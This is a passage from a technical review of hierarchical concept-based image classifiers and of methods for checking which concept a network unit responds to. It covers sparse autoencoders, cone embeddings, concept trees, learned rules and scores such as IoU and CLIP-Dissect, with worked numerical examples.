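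A program then named the discovered sub-concepts. For each one, it trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors to separate the pictures with the new label from all others. It applied this classifier to CLIP's text vectors for 20,000 common English words and chose the word with the highest score.

Twenty volunteers, mainly students, colleagues, friends and relatives of the researchers, evaluated a selection of these sub-concepts. They judged whether a sub-concept was an example of its parent and whether a picture showed the sub-concept. The controls used random words and random pictures.

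| Question | Discovered sub-concepts | Control |
|---|---|---|
| is it an example of the parent? | 67.9% | 4.0% |
| does the picture show it? | 54.8% | 0.9% |

The 67.9% includes the 7.3% of answers in which the two names were judged to mean the same thing. In those cases, the method had found another name for the parent rather than a narrower concept, so only 60.6% of answers supported the intended relation. For the pictures, 38.7% of answers were "no". A "no" could result from a fault in the feature or in its automatic name, and the study cannot separate the two.

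The controls were easy to beat because a random English word is almost never a kind of vehicle. A program that names a group of vehicle pictures will probably produce a vehicle-related word, even if the pictures have nothing more specific in common. A stronger control would apply the same naming procedure to features from an untrained SAE. For the picture question, using random pictures of the same parent concept as the control would test whether people can tell the discovered sub-concept from its siblings.

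### Hierarchies with more than two levels

Concept Splitting finds one level of sub-concepts below each labelled concept. *Digging Deeper* extends it with Multi-Level Concept Splitting (MLCS), which can start from "contains fruit" and look for "contains apples" and then "contains green apples".

An ordinary SAE is poorly suited to this task. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed that the pressure to use few features can make a parent feature stop responding when its child is present. In one language model, a feature for words starting with "s" was active on most such words but not on "short". The word "short" had its own feature, which also encoded its first letter, so the SAE could represent the word with one active feature instead of two. Similarly, a feature for apples could fail to respond to green apples, and labels derived from it would then exclude green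 apples from the apple category.

MLCS therefore uses a hierarchical SAE, a design that Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. Each top-level feature has its own small SAE, which runs only when that feature is active. The reconstruction is

x̂ = Σⱼ (zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ SAEⱼ(Vⱼx))

where j runs over the active top-level features. For each one, zⱼ is its activation and dⱼ its direction. The matrix Vⱼ projects x into a smaller space, where the small SAE looks for details, and Uⱼ projects the result back. In Muchane and colleagues' example, the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. The corgi feature cannot be active without its dog feature, which makes absorption harder.

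The hierarchical SAEs in MLCS have 4,096 top-level features, each with 512 features below it. That makes about 2.1 million candidates at the lower level, although the concept embeddings still have only 16 numbers. Choosing among the candidates is therefore a much larger problem than in Concept Splitting.

A matching model, Deep-HiCEM, represents the resulting tree and lets a user make corrections at any level. To test MLCS and Deep-HiCEM, the researchers built a second kitchen dataset with 12 recipes and several varieties of apple, potato and pepper. *Digging Deeper* reports that MLCS found recognisable concepts that were absent from the training labels, and that Deep-HiCEMs remained accurate. Correcting the original broad concepts worked as well in Deep-HiCEMs as in a HiCEM.

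Corrections to the discovered concepts usually improved accuracy, but some reduced it, particularly in the new kitchens. The researchers suspect errors or biases in the discovered labels. An error could arise, for example, because the recipes always use the same variety of apple in apple crumble, so a feature that seems to represent that variety might respond to the other ingredients instead. If the same variety then appeared in a fruit salad and a user correctly marked it as present, the correction could push the prediction towards crumble.

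## Enforcing parent and child relations in the model

A model can contradict its tree of concepts, whether a person wrote the tree or a program discovered it. HIL-CBM's two predictions disagreed with the class tree on 15.6% of ImageNet pictures, even though training rewarded agreement. Four other designs build the relations into the computation by restricting which concepts can appear together, giving each concept a region that should contain its sub-concepts, splitting the classifier into a series of branches, or predicting some concepts from others with written rules.

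### Choosing concepts along one path

Some classifiers explain a picture by writing its CLIP vector as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) is a standard way to find these concepts. It picks the concept vector whose direction is closest to the picture's vector, subtracts the part this concept accounts for, and then picks the concept closest to what is left, called the residual. After each pick, it refits the weights of all the concepts chosen so far. OMP doesn't enforce parent and child relations, so it can pick "animal" first and "vehicle" second.

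In *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, Nguyen, Ding and Vidal change both the vectors and the search. Their method, HCEP, represents each class by the average CLIP vector of its pictures and each broader concept by the average of its children's vectors. The search does not use these vectors directly. It uses the steps between them, dⱼ = aⱼ − a_parent(j), where the root of the tree is at zero. The vector for "cat" is then the sum of the steps that lead to it:

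a_cat = a_animal + (a_mammal − a_animal) + (a_cat − a_mammal)

If the search used the concept vectors themselves, the shortest explanation for a picture of a cat would be just "cat".

At each stage, HCEP selects only from the children of the concept it selected last, so the result is always a path down from the root. The example below uses invented vectors and a hierarchy with two levels. For simplicity, "animal" is not the average of its children, and the table leaves out the kinds of vehicle.

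| Concept | Vector | Step from parent |
|---|---|---|
| animal | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| vehicle | (0, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 2) |
| cat | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| dog | (2, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |

Suppose a photograph of a cat in a car has the vector (2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.6). Both methods choose "animal" first, with a cosine similarity of 0.93, which leaves a residual of (0, 0.5, 0.1, 0.6). The similarities to this residual are 0.76 for "vehicle", 0.64 for "cat" and 0.13 for "dog". Ordinary OMP therefore explains the picture as "animal, vehicle". HCEP can choose only between "cat" and "dog", so it explains the picture as "animal, cat".

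HCEP's answer is consistent with the tree but fits the picture slightly less well, with a final residual of length 0.61 instead of 0.51. The picture does contain a vehicle, but HCEP assumes that the concepts in a picture form a single path, so it cannot report both the cat and the car.

A wrong first choice would also force every later choice into the wrong part of the tree. HCEP reduces this risk with beam search, which keeps several partial paths and ranks them by their residuals. If the picture's vector were (1, 0.9, 0, 1.1), the best first choice would be "vehicle". A search that kept two paths would also follow "animal", and the path "animal, cat" would leave a residual of length 1.1. Unless some kind of vehicle accounted for part of the rest, the path through "vehicle" would leave 1.35, so the search would recover the cat. On ImageNet, HCEP keeps 32 paths.

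Nguyen and colleagues also prove a limit on the trees that a space of fixed dimension can hold. The proof requires each step to be at right angles to the parent's vector and siblings to be equally far apart. A tree with L levels and b children per concept then needs at least

d ≥ L + b − 1

dimensions. Each level uses up one dimension, and b equally spaced siblings need b − 1 more. WordNet's hierarchy for ImageNet has 14 levels and up to 25 children per concept, so it needs 38 dimensions, and CLIP has 768.

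This limit is therefore easy to meet, but the space around each concept also has to shrink with depth. The descendants of a concept should lie inside a cone around it, and the cones of siblings should not overlap. In the arrangement that Nguyen and colleagues prove to work, each cone's half-angle is at most 1/b of the one above it. With 25 children per concept and a half-angle of 85 degrees at the top level, the half-angle would be at most 3.4 degrees at the second level and 0.14 at the third. Better arrangements probably exist, since the proof places siblings side by side in a plane and doesn't use the other dimensions.

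They report that the steps from parent to child in CLIP's vectors for ImageNet are nearly at right angles to the parents' vectors. Averaging partly explains this. If a parent is the average of its children, the steps to the children add up to zero, so their dot products with the parent's vector must also average zero. If the parent has exactly two children, averaging also makes the two steps point in opposite directions. The published search ignores the sign when it compares directions, so it cannot determine which of two such siblings fits better. The sign of the weight still records the difference, and the final classifier can use it.

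HCEP recovered the correct path more accurately than ordinary OMP on synthetic data with seven levels. On ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the concepts it selected matched the correct path better than those of OMP or a concept bottleneck model. Its classification accuracy was similar to theirs, and higher when each class had few training images.

The correct path here is the list of the true class's ancestors. A classifier with no concepts could look up the ancestors of its predicted class in WordNet and produce a perfect path whenever that class was right. Comparing HCEP with such a lookup would show how much the search adds. HCEP's final prediction comes from a linear classifier trained on the weights of the chosen steps, so a path that ends in "cat" could still lead to the answer "dog".

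The steps have no names, so the researchers compared each one with phrases in CLIP's space and asked GPT-5 to summarise the closest matches. The summary for the step from "bear" to "polar bear" was "thick matte white fur blending with snow". But the matches also included "white cue ball", so the step may represent whiteness more than fur.

### Concepts as cones

Nguyen and colleagues suggest hyperbolic space as an alternative for deep trees, because its volume grows exponentially with distance from the origin, much as the number of concepts in a tree grows with depth. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) builds a classifier on HyCoCLIP, a relative of CLIP that places images and phrases in hyperbolic space. HyCoCLIP is trained to place general concepts near the origin and more specific ones inside cones that open outwards from the general ones.

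The cone of a concept c has the half-angle

ω = arcsin(2K / (√κ ‖c‖))

where ‖c‖ measures how far the concept is from the origin, κ = 0.1 sets the curvature of the space, and K = 0.04 sets the width of the cones. A general concept with ‖c‖ = 0.27 has a half-angle of about 70 degrees, and a more specific one with ‖c‖ = 0.5 has about 30 degrees.

Let φ be the angle between the cone's axis and the direction from the concept to the picture. The concept's activation is

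a = max(0, η − φ/ω)

A picture is inside the cone if φ/ω is below 1. The threshold η sets how far outside the cone a picture can be and still activate the concept. If ω is 40 degrees and φ is 52 degrees, φ/ω is 1.3, so the concept has an activation of 0.2 when η is 1.5 and is inactive when η is 1.2. A sparse linear layer, the only part that needs training, predicts the class from these activations.

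If η were 1 and every sub-concept lay inside its parent's cone, any picture in the sub-concept's cone would also be in the parent's. The paper describes the activations as hierarchically consistent "by construction" on this basis. But the experiments use values of η above 1, and a typical sub-concept lies well outside its parent's cone. Uyterlinde and colleagues measured how much wider a cone would have to be to contain true sub-concepts from WordNet. Across 4,504 pairs, the factor was roughly 8.62 × (‖c‖ − 0.09), which is 1.6 for a parent with ‖c‖ = 0.27 and 2.7 for one with ‖c‖ = 0.4.

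They measure the result with a score for hierarchical consistency:

consistency = 1 − (active sub-concepts whose parent is inactive) / (active sub-concepts)

A model could score 1 by activating every concept for every picture, so the researchers set the comparison models' thresholds to give all models the same average number of active concepts. The flat model in the table scores phrases by cosine similarity, using a CLIP model trained on the same 20 million captioned pictures as HyCoCLIP. The larger model is a version of CLIP in ordinary space that had 20 times as much training data and extra training on hierarchies.

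| η | Scenes, flat | Scenes, hyperbolic | Scenes, larger | ImageNet, flat | ImageNet, hyperbolic | ImageNet, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 1.3 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

At the strictest threshold, the hyperbolic model's consistency is 104.7% higher than the flat model's on scenes and 102.9% higher on ImageNet, but the flat model's scores are very low. Even in the hyperbolic model, 83% of the active sub-concepts on scenes and 67% on ImageNet have an inactive parent.

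Consistency should fall somewhat as the threshold tightens. If each concept were active independently in a share p of pictures, consistency would be about p, so a model with fewer active concepts would score lower. But if the hierarchy held by construction, consistency would not depend on the threshold in this way.

The cones improved consistency on scenes. Scoring phrases by cosine similarity with the same HyCoCLIP vectors gave a consistency of 0.44 at the loosest threshold and 0.05 at the strictest, compared with 0.84 and 0.17 for the cones. The comparison with the larger model is less clear, because the larger model was more consistent at the η values the researchers chose for classification, 1.4 on scenes and 1.5 on ImageNet.

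The hyperbolic model is most useful when each class can depend on only a few concepts. With an average of ten concepts per class, it reached 34.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 15.3% for the flat model. With no limit, the hyperbolic model reached 58.1%, the flat model reached 55.3%, and a flat model using a version of CLIP trained on 400 million pictures reached 73.8%.

The model also uses the tree to spread a user's corrections. When a user switches off a concept, the model widens that concept's cone by the factor measured on WordNet and switches off every concept inside it. In one example, the model mistakes a locker room for a server room. Switching off "electrical equipment" alone leaves the prediction wrong, but it becomes correct when the model also switches off "circuit breaker" and "technical equipment". Corrections to concepts absent from the picture fixed 19% more predictions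 than in the flat model.

But "technical equipment" is, if anything, broader than "electrical equipment", so the correction doesn't justify switching it off. The model relies on the positions of the phrases, which only approximate the relation between a kind and its subkinds. Corrections also spread in only one direction. Switching off "dog" should switch off "border collie", but the method has no rule that activates "dog" when a user confirms "border collie".

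The model also discards about a fifth of the listed concepts because they lie too close to the origin and would therefore be active for most pictures. This improves accuracy but removes some of the broadest parent concepts, much as the filters of Oikarinen and colleagues removed "animal".

The method performs poorly on birds, where its accuracy peaked at 45.3%, compared with 58.7% for a linear classifier using the same features without concepts. Uyterlinde and colleagues point out that birds differ in local attributes such as "spotted wing", which have no obvious place in a hierarchy of kinds.

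### A small bottleneck at each branch

HCEP and the hyperbolic model organise concepts, but both predict the class with a single linear layer. In Wang and Paschke's Concept Flow Models, each class is the end of a path through a tree built by clustering the classes' CLIP vectors. To keep the tree shallow, the method removes branching points that separate very similar groups. A language model names the remaining groups and writes phrases for the classes, and each branching point gets the phrases that best distinguish the classes.

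For a picture with the CLIP vector z, branching point v gives its child j the probability

p(v → j) = softmaxⱼ(z C_vᵀ W_v / T_v)

Here z C_vᵀ is the list of similarities between the picture and the phrases at v. The matrix W_v contains a learned weight from each phrase to each child, and T_v controls how sharply the model favours the best child. To score a class, the model multiplies these probabilities along the path to it and adjusts the result by the learned correction. Training penalises only errors in the final class.

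The table compares these models with a linear classifier on CLIP's features and with LaBo. Both concept models use the same total number of phrases. The number of effective concepts is the average number of phrases that contribute to a class's score.

| Dataset | No concepts | LaBo | Concept Flow | Effective concepts, LaBo | Effective concepts, Concept Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 90.9% | 91.6% | 58 | 7 |
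| CIFAR-100 | 77.5% | 71.0% | 72.3% | 184 | 55 |
| human actions | 95.0% | 84.6% | 84.6% | 191 | 46 |
| birds | 71.7% | 65.1% | 65.7% | 358 | 109 |
| TinyImageNet | 75.3% | 69.9% | 70.8% | 369 | 92 |
| ImageNet | 73.0% | 72.9% | 72.9% | 868 | 339 |

The two concept models differ mainly in how many phrases each class uses, and random phrases help Concept Flow Models less than they help a flat model. However, the trees are very shallow, with four branching points each, except for the ImageNet tree, which has five. For 200 bird classes, each of the four points has about 50 children, so most of the classification still happens in a few fairly large, flat bottlenecks.

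Deeper trees were less accurate. With a fixed number of phrases, more branching points leave fewer phrases for each one, and mistakes accumulate along the path. The tree structure itself reduced accuracy very little. When Wang and Paschke let each branching point use CLIP's features directly, without phrases, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.7%, almost the same as for the linear classifier. An extra penalty for wrong turns at each branching point lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 91.1%.

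High accuracy is weak evidence that a tree is sensible, at least when there are few classes. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, a tree that grouped the classes at random reached 90.8% accuracy, only 1.5 points below the tree built from CLIP's vectors. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the difference was about 11 points.

Phrases along a correct path can also be wrong. In one example, the model correctly recognises the weightlifting movement "clean and jerk", but the phrases with the highest activations at the first branching point include "standing musician posture" and "child-sized cleaning tool". Wang and Paschke suspect that the second comes from the word "clean" in the class name. The phrases describe what is in the picture, such as the plates on the barbell, only at the last branching point.

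### Rules that predict one concept from others

The tree in a Concept Flow Model connects classes, and its phrases don't depend on one another. Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) instead link the concepts themselves in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*. Their model predicts a few source concepts directly from the picture and works out the others with rules such as "black throat if not yellow throat". It learns the rules and the choice of source concepts from labelled pictures.

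In each rule, every other concept is required to be present, required to be absent, or irrelevant. This format comes from *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024), which used rules only to predict the final answer. The newer model stores several rules for each concept, and a neural network called the selector gives each one a probability that depends on the picture. For concept i,

P(cᵢ = 1) = Σₖ P(rule k) · ruleₖ(other concepts)

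where ruleₖ is 1 if all the rule's conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The other concepts enter as plain yes or no values, obtained by rounding their probabilities.

For example, suppose a model has only two of the rules that Debot and colleagues report for "black throat":

- not yellow throat
- black upperparts, brown forehead and not yellow throat

A bird has black upperparts, no yellow throat and no brown forehead. If the selector gives the rules probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the probability of a black throat is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. If a user then marks the throat as yellow, neither rule holds, and the probability falls to 0 whatever probabilities the selector assigns.

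To avoid circular definitions, the model learns a priority for each concept and uses a concept only in rules that predict lower-priority concepts. Debot and colleagues call the concepts in a rule parents, but they need not be broader than the concept they predict. Among the rules learned from CIFAR-10 are "hooves if long neck" and "engines if four wheels". Long necks and hooves tend to appear together, in this case on horses, but a long neck is not a kind of hoof or a part of one. The links therefore reflect what is useful for prediction, and Debot and colleagues stress that they do not claim to find causes.

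The researchers tested the model on birds, CIFAR-10, pairs of handwritten digits and an artificial dataset with strongly related concepts. It identified concepts about as accurately as three other kinds of model. Correcting some concepts improved its remaining predictions much more than it improved those of a model that predicts each concept separately. But when they chose at random which concepts to correct, a model based on correlations between concepts did better on birds.

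People can also write rules themselves. For the handwritten digits, the researchers supplied rules that defined 18 concepts in terms of ten others, and the model then needed far fewer concept labels. A label for a sum could train the digit detectors through the rules of addition.

The weak point is the selector. Debot and colleagues prove that the model can represent any yes-or-no classifier with just two rules per concept. Their proof uses the rules "A if B" and "A if not B". Whatever the value of B, exactly one of these rules predicts A, so the selector can produce either answer by choosing between them. The neural network would then make the whole decision, even though the explanation would display a readable rule.

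The selector brings back the flexibility that Gédéon wanted to remove from the flower prototype with a fixed combining rule. But a person can check for such pairs because all the rules are stored in readable form. If every rule for "black throat" requires "not yellow throat", the model can never predict both at once. A program can verify constraints like this before anyone uses the model.

### What the structure guarantees

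The four designs rule out different mistakes. The table shows which properties follow from each model's structure and which depend on its training or the vectors it uses.

| Design | Guaranteed by the structure | Only encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| HCEP | the chosen concepts form one path from the root | the path fits the picture, and the predicted class is at its end |
| hyperbolic model | switching off a concept switches off everything in its widened cone | an active sub-concept has an active parent, and the cone contains the right concepts |
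| Concept Flow Model | each class has one path, and its score uses only the phrases on that path | the phrases describe the picture, and the groups make sense |
| rule-based reasoner | the links form no loops, and each prediction follows from the stored rules and their probabilities | the rules state real relations, and the selector doesn't make the decision alone |

None of these models requires a broad concept to be computed from its sub-concepts, the way InceptionV1 detects a car from windows and wheels. HCEP and Concept Flow Models start with broad groups and narrow them down. The hyperbolic model computes each activation separately from the same picture vector. The rule-based reasoner could learn to predict a whole from its parts, but could equally learn the reverse.

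### Consistent answers can still be wrong

Hierarchical consistency measures whether a model's parent and child labels agree with each other, not whether they match the image, so a model that labelled every cat "vehicle" and "car" would score 1. Designs that force these labels to agree can also make an early mistake harder to undo.

In one of Wang and Paschke's examples, the model classifies a photograph of a parking meter as a reel. At the first branching point, it correctly identifies an object or structure. At the second, it assigns 69.2% to "everyday objects and apparel" and 30.8% to "structures and vehicles", where the parking meter probably belongs. At the next branching point within the first group, it gives "reel" a probability of 99.2%.

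That last figure means only that, if the picture shows one of the everyday objects, it is almost certainly a reel. The branching point has no "none of these" option. The probability of the whole path is 0.692 × 0.992 ≈ 0.687. Even if the other branch had given the parking meter a probability of 1, its path could have reached only 0.308. Nothing further down the tree could have changed the answer, apart from the learned corrections for each class.

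A Concept Flow Model compares complete paths, so it can predict a class outside the branch it first preferred. Suppose the first branching point gives 55% to animals and 45% to vehicles. If the animals' share is split equally between cats and dogs, each gets 27.5%. If 90% of the vehicles' share goes to cars, they get 40.5%, and the model predicts "car". HCEP's beam search can also recover from a wrong early preference, as long as the correct path stays among those it keeps.

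The rule-based reasoner cannot recover from a mistake this way, because it rounds each concept's probability to 0 or 1 before using it in a rule. If the probability of a yellow throat rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the rules in the earlier example change "black throat" from possible to impossible. The model also learns its rules from the true values of the other concepts, so it isn't trained to handle mistaken ones. Correcting the yellow throat also repairs everything that depends on it, but a user has to notice the mistake first. With HIL-CBM, a user can at least tell that something is wrong when the model predicts both "cat" and "golden retriever" for the same picture.

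## Measuring which concept a unit responds to

A consistent tree or a readable rule is useful only if each unit responds to the concept in its label. If the "yellow throat" unit responds to yellow flowers instead, any tree or rule that uses it will be misleading. Researchers usually check a unit by comparing its activations with a record of where the concept appears. They developed these tests for ordinary networks, whose units have no labels, but the tests also work on units trained to represent a concept.

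### Overlap with a labelled area

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scored each unit, meaning each channel of a convolutional network, on how well it outlines a concept. It combined several collections of photographs in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel, and tested every unit against 1,197 concepts. The aeroplane unit in VGG-16 came from a later version of this method.

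For each unit, the program collects the activations at every position in every picture and finds the threshold that only 0.5% of them exceed. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the picture and marks the positions above the threshold. It then calculates the intersection over union (IoU), which is the Jaccard index applied to areas:

IoU = (area both marked and labelled) / (area marked, labelled or both)

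In this invented picture of 16 squares, P marks a square that only the petal label covers, U marks one where only the unit is above its threshold, and B marks one where the label covers the square and the unit is above its threshold.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | – | P | B | U |
| **2** | – | P | B | – |
| **3** | – | – | – | – |
| **4** | – | – | – | – |

Two squares are both marked and labelled, and five are marked, labelled or both, so the IoU is 2/5 = 0.4. The program adds up both areas over all pictures before dividing. If a second picture has no petals but the unit is active on three squares of a white plate, the IoU falls to 2/8 = 0.25.

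A unit counts as a detector if its IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since only about 8% of each area has to overlap if the marked and labelled areas are equally large. But it is harder to reach for broad concepts, because the marked area is always 0.5% of the total. If a concept covers 20% of the total, even a perfect detector can score at most 0.005/0.2 = 0.025. "Animal" covers at least as much area as "dog", so the test is more likely to miss parent concepts than their sub-concepts. The test also keeps only the best label for each unit, although one unit in the network GoogLeNet responded to both horses and dogs.

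Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match concepts better than mixtures of units do. They applied a random rotation to a 256-unit layer of a scene classifier, which replaced each unit with a mixture of all of them. The number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could reverse it, so a layer can contain a concept without having a unit for it. Batch normalisation also reduced the number of matching units, perhaps because it lets training rotate the axes more easily. Concept whitening chooses a rotation that aligns units with concepts, rather than a random one.

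### Labels without marked pixels

Marking pixels is expensive, and Network Dissection cannot find a concept that nobody has marked. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, use CLIP to supply the labels instead. Their method needs a set of pictures and a list of phrases, such as the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP first scores every picture against every phrase, and a softmax turns each picture's scores into probabilities p(t|x) for phrase t and picture x. The program then records the unit's average activation on each picture. Finally, it gives the unit the phrase with the highest value of

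score(t) = Σₓ ln(1 + wₓ(p(t|x) − 1)) − ln p(t)

The weight wₓ falls from 0.998 for the picture with the highest activation to 0.97 for the hundredth, so each of these pictures adds about ln p(t|x). All other pictures have a weight of 0 and add nothing. The last term lowers the score of vague phrases, because p(t) measures how well the phrase fits the top pictures of the layer's units in general.

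Units in the final layer of a classifier can be used to test a labelling method, because each one stands for a known class. CLIP-Dissect named 95% of ResNet50's final units correctly when choosing from ImageNet's 1,000 class names. Choosing names by plain cosine similarity got only 15.9% right. CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of ResNet50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

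CLIP-Dissect can name a concept that appears in none of the pictures. Using CIFAR-100, which has no pictures of dogs, it correctly named 46 of the 118 units for dog breeds. But the method ignores where in the picture a unit is active, and it can label a unit with an object when the unit detects only a simple property of that object. It gave the label "zebra" to an early unit that probably detects stripes, and "underwater" to one that probably detects blue.

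### Scores that accept the wrong label

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scores themselves. In their example, a unit is active on pets, and the six test pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. They treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, so recall is the share of pictures activating the unit that show the concept, and precision is the share of pictures showing the concept that activate the unit.

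| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a unit responds to pets, recall cannot distinguish the correct label "pet" from "animal", and precision cannot distinguish it from "dog" or "cat". These faults are serious for a hierarchy because the wrong labels are the parent and children of the correct one.

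The researchers turned this into two tests. One randomly removes half of a correct concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The other adds random labels until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A good score should fall both times. They applied the tests to 18 scores, using units from vision and language models. The table shows, for ten of the scores, the share of units whose score fell noticeably. A score passed if this share exceeded 90% in both columns and in matching tests on simulated units.

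| Score | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | pass |
| area under the precision–recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | pass |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 93.7% | 99.8% | pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |
| recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fail |
| precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |
| accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fail |
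| ROC-AUC, with the unit as detector | 52.8% | 100.0% | fail |
| correlation, on top and random pictures only | 87.8% | 60.3% | fail |

No other score passed. The result for WPMI, a simpler relative of the score in CLIP-Dissect, depended on its settings.

Most failures come from rare concepts. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pictures show pets, and ten of these show dogs. A unit labelled "dog" activates equally on all the pet pictures and not at all on the rest. Each dog picture ranks above the 980 pictures without pets and ties with the ten of other pets, so the ROC-AUC is (980 + 5)/990 ≈ 0.995. The IoU is only 10/20 = 0.5.

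This affects the ROC-AUC sub-concept scores of Barton and colleagues and of Hill and colleagues. These scores are still useful for comparing models on the same concepts, but a value near 1 does not show that the label is narrow enough.

Oikarinen and colleagues also checked how reliably each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for units with known concepts. On a scale where guessing gives about 0 and perfect ranking gives 1, correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. Cosine similarity reached 0.87, but it is sensitive to a unit's average activation, so correlation is probably the safer choice. Passing the two tests is necessary but does not make a score reliable in every case.

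### Three ways to overrate a unit

Even a sound score misleads if its labels come from the model that trained the unit. The units of a label-free bottleneck learn to copy CLIP's scores, so a test that uses CLIP mostly measures how well they copy. Suppose CLIP labels 100 pictures as having striped wings, 60 of them correctly, and misses another 20 that have them. A unit that copies CLIP perfectly has an IoU of 1 with CLIP's labels but 60/120 = 0.5 with the true ones. The test needs labels from people or from software that records what it draws. It also needs new pictures, since a name chosen to fit one set of pictures will fit that set too well. In the HiCEM study, volunteers judged names that CLIP had chosen, which is a partly independent check. The raters of HIL-CBM judged whole explanations rather than single units.

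Leaving out the units that matched nothing also inflates the result. Bau and colleagues asked raters whether their labels described the areas where units of AlexNet were most active. In the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of these labels and 91% of labels written by people. But the study covered only the 194 of 256 units for which raters had already agreed with a human description. If the other units count as failures, the 71% falls to 54%.

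CLIP-Dissect shows the same effect. Two evaluators gave its labels for 500 randomly chosen units an average score of 0.655 on a scale from 0 to 1. Oikarinen and Weng then set a cutoff on the method's own similarity score so that the units above it averaged 0.75. Between 20% and 30% of units fell below the cutoff. Using only the units that pass is reasonable, but their average does not describe the whole layer. Hill and colleagues' averages have the same limitation.

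Many studies also look only at the pictures with the highest activations. A rater who sees just these pictures measures recall, so "animal" would get a perfect score as a label for the pet unit. The ratings of the label-free bottleneck's units have this problem too. Oikarinen and Weng looked further down the ranking and found that labels usually fitted the top 0.1% of pictures, while pictures from the top 1% and 5% often had only a slight connection to the label. Colour labels continued to fit better than object labels. The weaker activations matter because the next layer multiplies them by the same weights as the strong ones.

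Adding some random pictures to those that activate the unit most strongly does not solve the problem, as the last row of the table shows. Half of that sample still comes from the top, so a score computed on it behaves much like recall. A random sample of all pictures would be better, but for a rare concept it has to be large, because most pictures will neither contain the concept nor activate the unit.

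### One unit at several levels

Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect give each unit a single label. *HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) instead measures how much each unit contributes to every concept in a hierarchy. It uses classifiers trained only on ImageNet's narrow classes and takes broader concepts, such as "mammal" and "animal", from WordNet.

HINT first uses gradients to find the positions in a layer's activation map that matter most for a concept. It then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations at these positions from those of other concepts and the background. HINT measures each unit's contribution to this classifier with Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a joint result among the players who produced it. The size of a unit's weight would be a poor measure because units can be useful in combination.

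Suppose a bird classifier's output is 0.5 without units A and B, 0.6 with A alone, 0.5 with B alone and 0.9 with both. Unit A adds 0.1 on its own and 0.4 when B is present, so its share of the gain is the average, 0.25. Unit B adds 0 on its own and 0.3 when A is present, so its share is 0.15. The shares add up to the total gain of 0.4. With hundreds of units, HINT estimates these averages from random combinations of units, giving random values to the units left out of each combination.

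HINT also drops the sign of each contribution. A unit that reliably lowers the bird score gets as much credit as one that raises it, so a unit with a large share is informative about birds but may not respond to them.

In the last convolutional stage of VGG-19, unit 445 contributed most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and also contributed to "canine". Every carnivore in the hierarchy is also a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal, so a unit that responded to fur, for example, would help at all four levels.

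The result counts against a one-to-one map between units and concepts, even though the layer clearly contains information about the hierarchy. Unit 445's activation does not indicate which of the four concepts is present, and changing it by hand to correct "carnivore" would also change the evidence for "animal". Each concept also drew on several units, so the relation is many-to-many. A hierarchy does not require separate units, since a single unit could represent a whole chain by how strongly it activates, with activations above 1 for any animal, above 2 for a mammal and above 3 for a carnivore.

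Some of the sharing does not follow the hierarchy. Unit 199 contributed to "bird", "mammal" and "car", and the bird classifier also responded to car wheels.

To check the contributions, Wang and colleagues used only the highest-ranked units to locate objects in pictures. Twenty units chosen by Shapley value located objects better than 20 chosen by classifier weight or at random. The number of units that share a concept seems to vary between networks. When the team used an "animal" classifier to locate birds, 10% of the units in a layer of VGG-16 gave slightly higher accuracy than 80% of them did (66.6% against 64.8%). In ResNet50, using 80% of the units instead of 10% raised accuracy from 60.2% to 80.2%.

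HINT can assess only the concepts in its hierarchy and none narrower than the original classes, so it could not have found a network's petal or wheel detectors.

### Splitting concepts and linking layers

Since single units are often ambiguous, some methods look for combinations of units. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, start with pictures that a network assigns to one class and cut them into crops. They store the crops' activations in a matrix A and approximate it as

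A ≈ UWᵀ, with no negative entries in U or W

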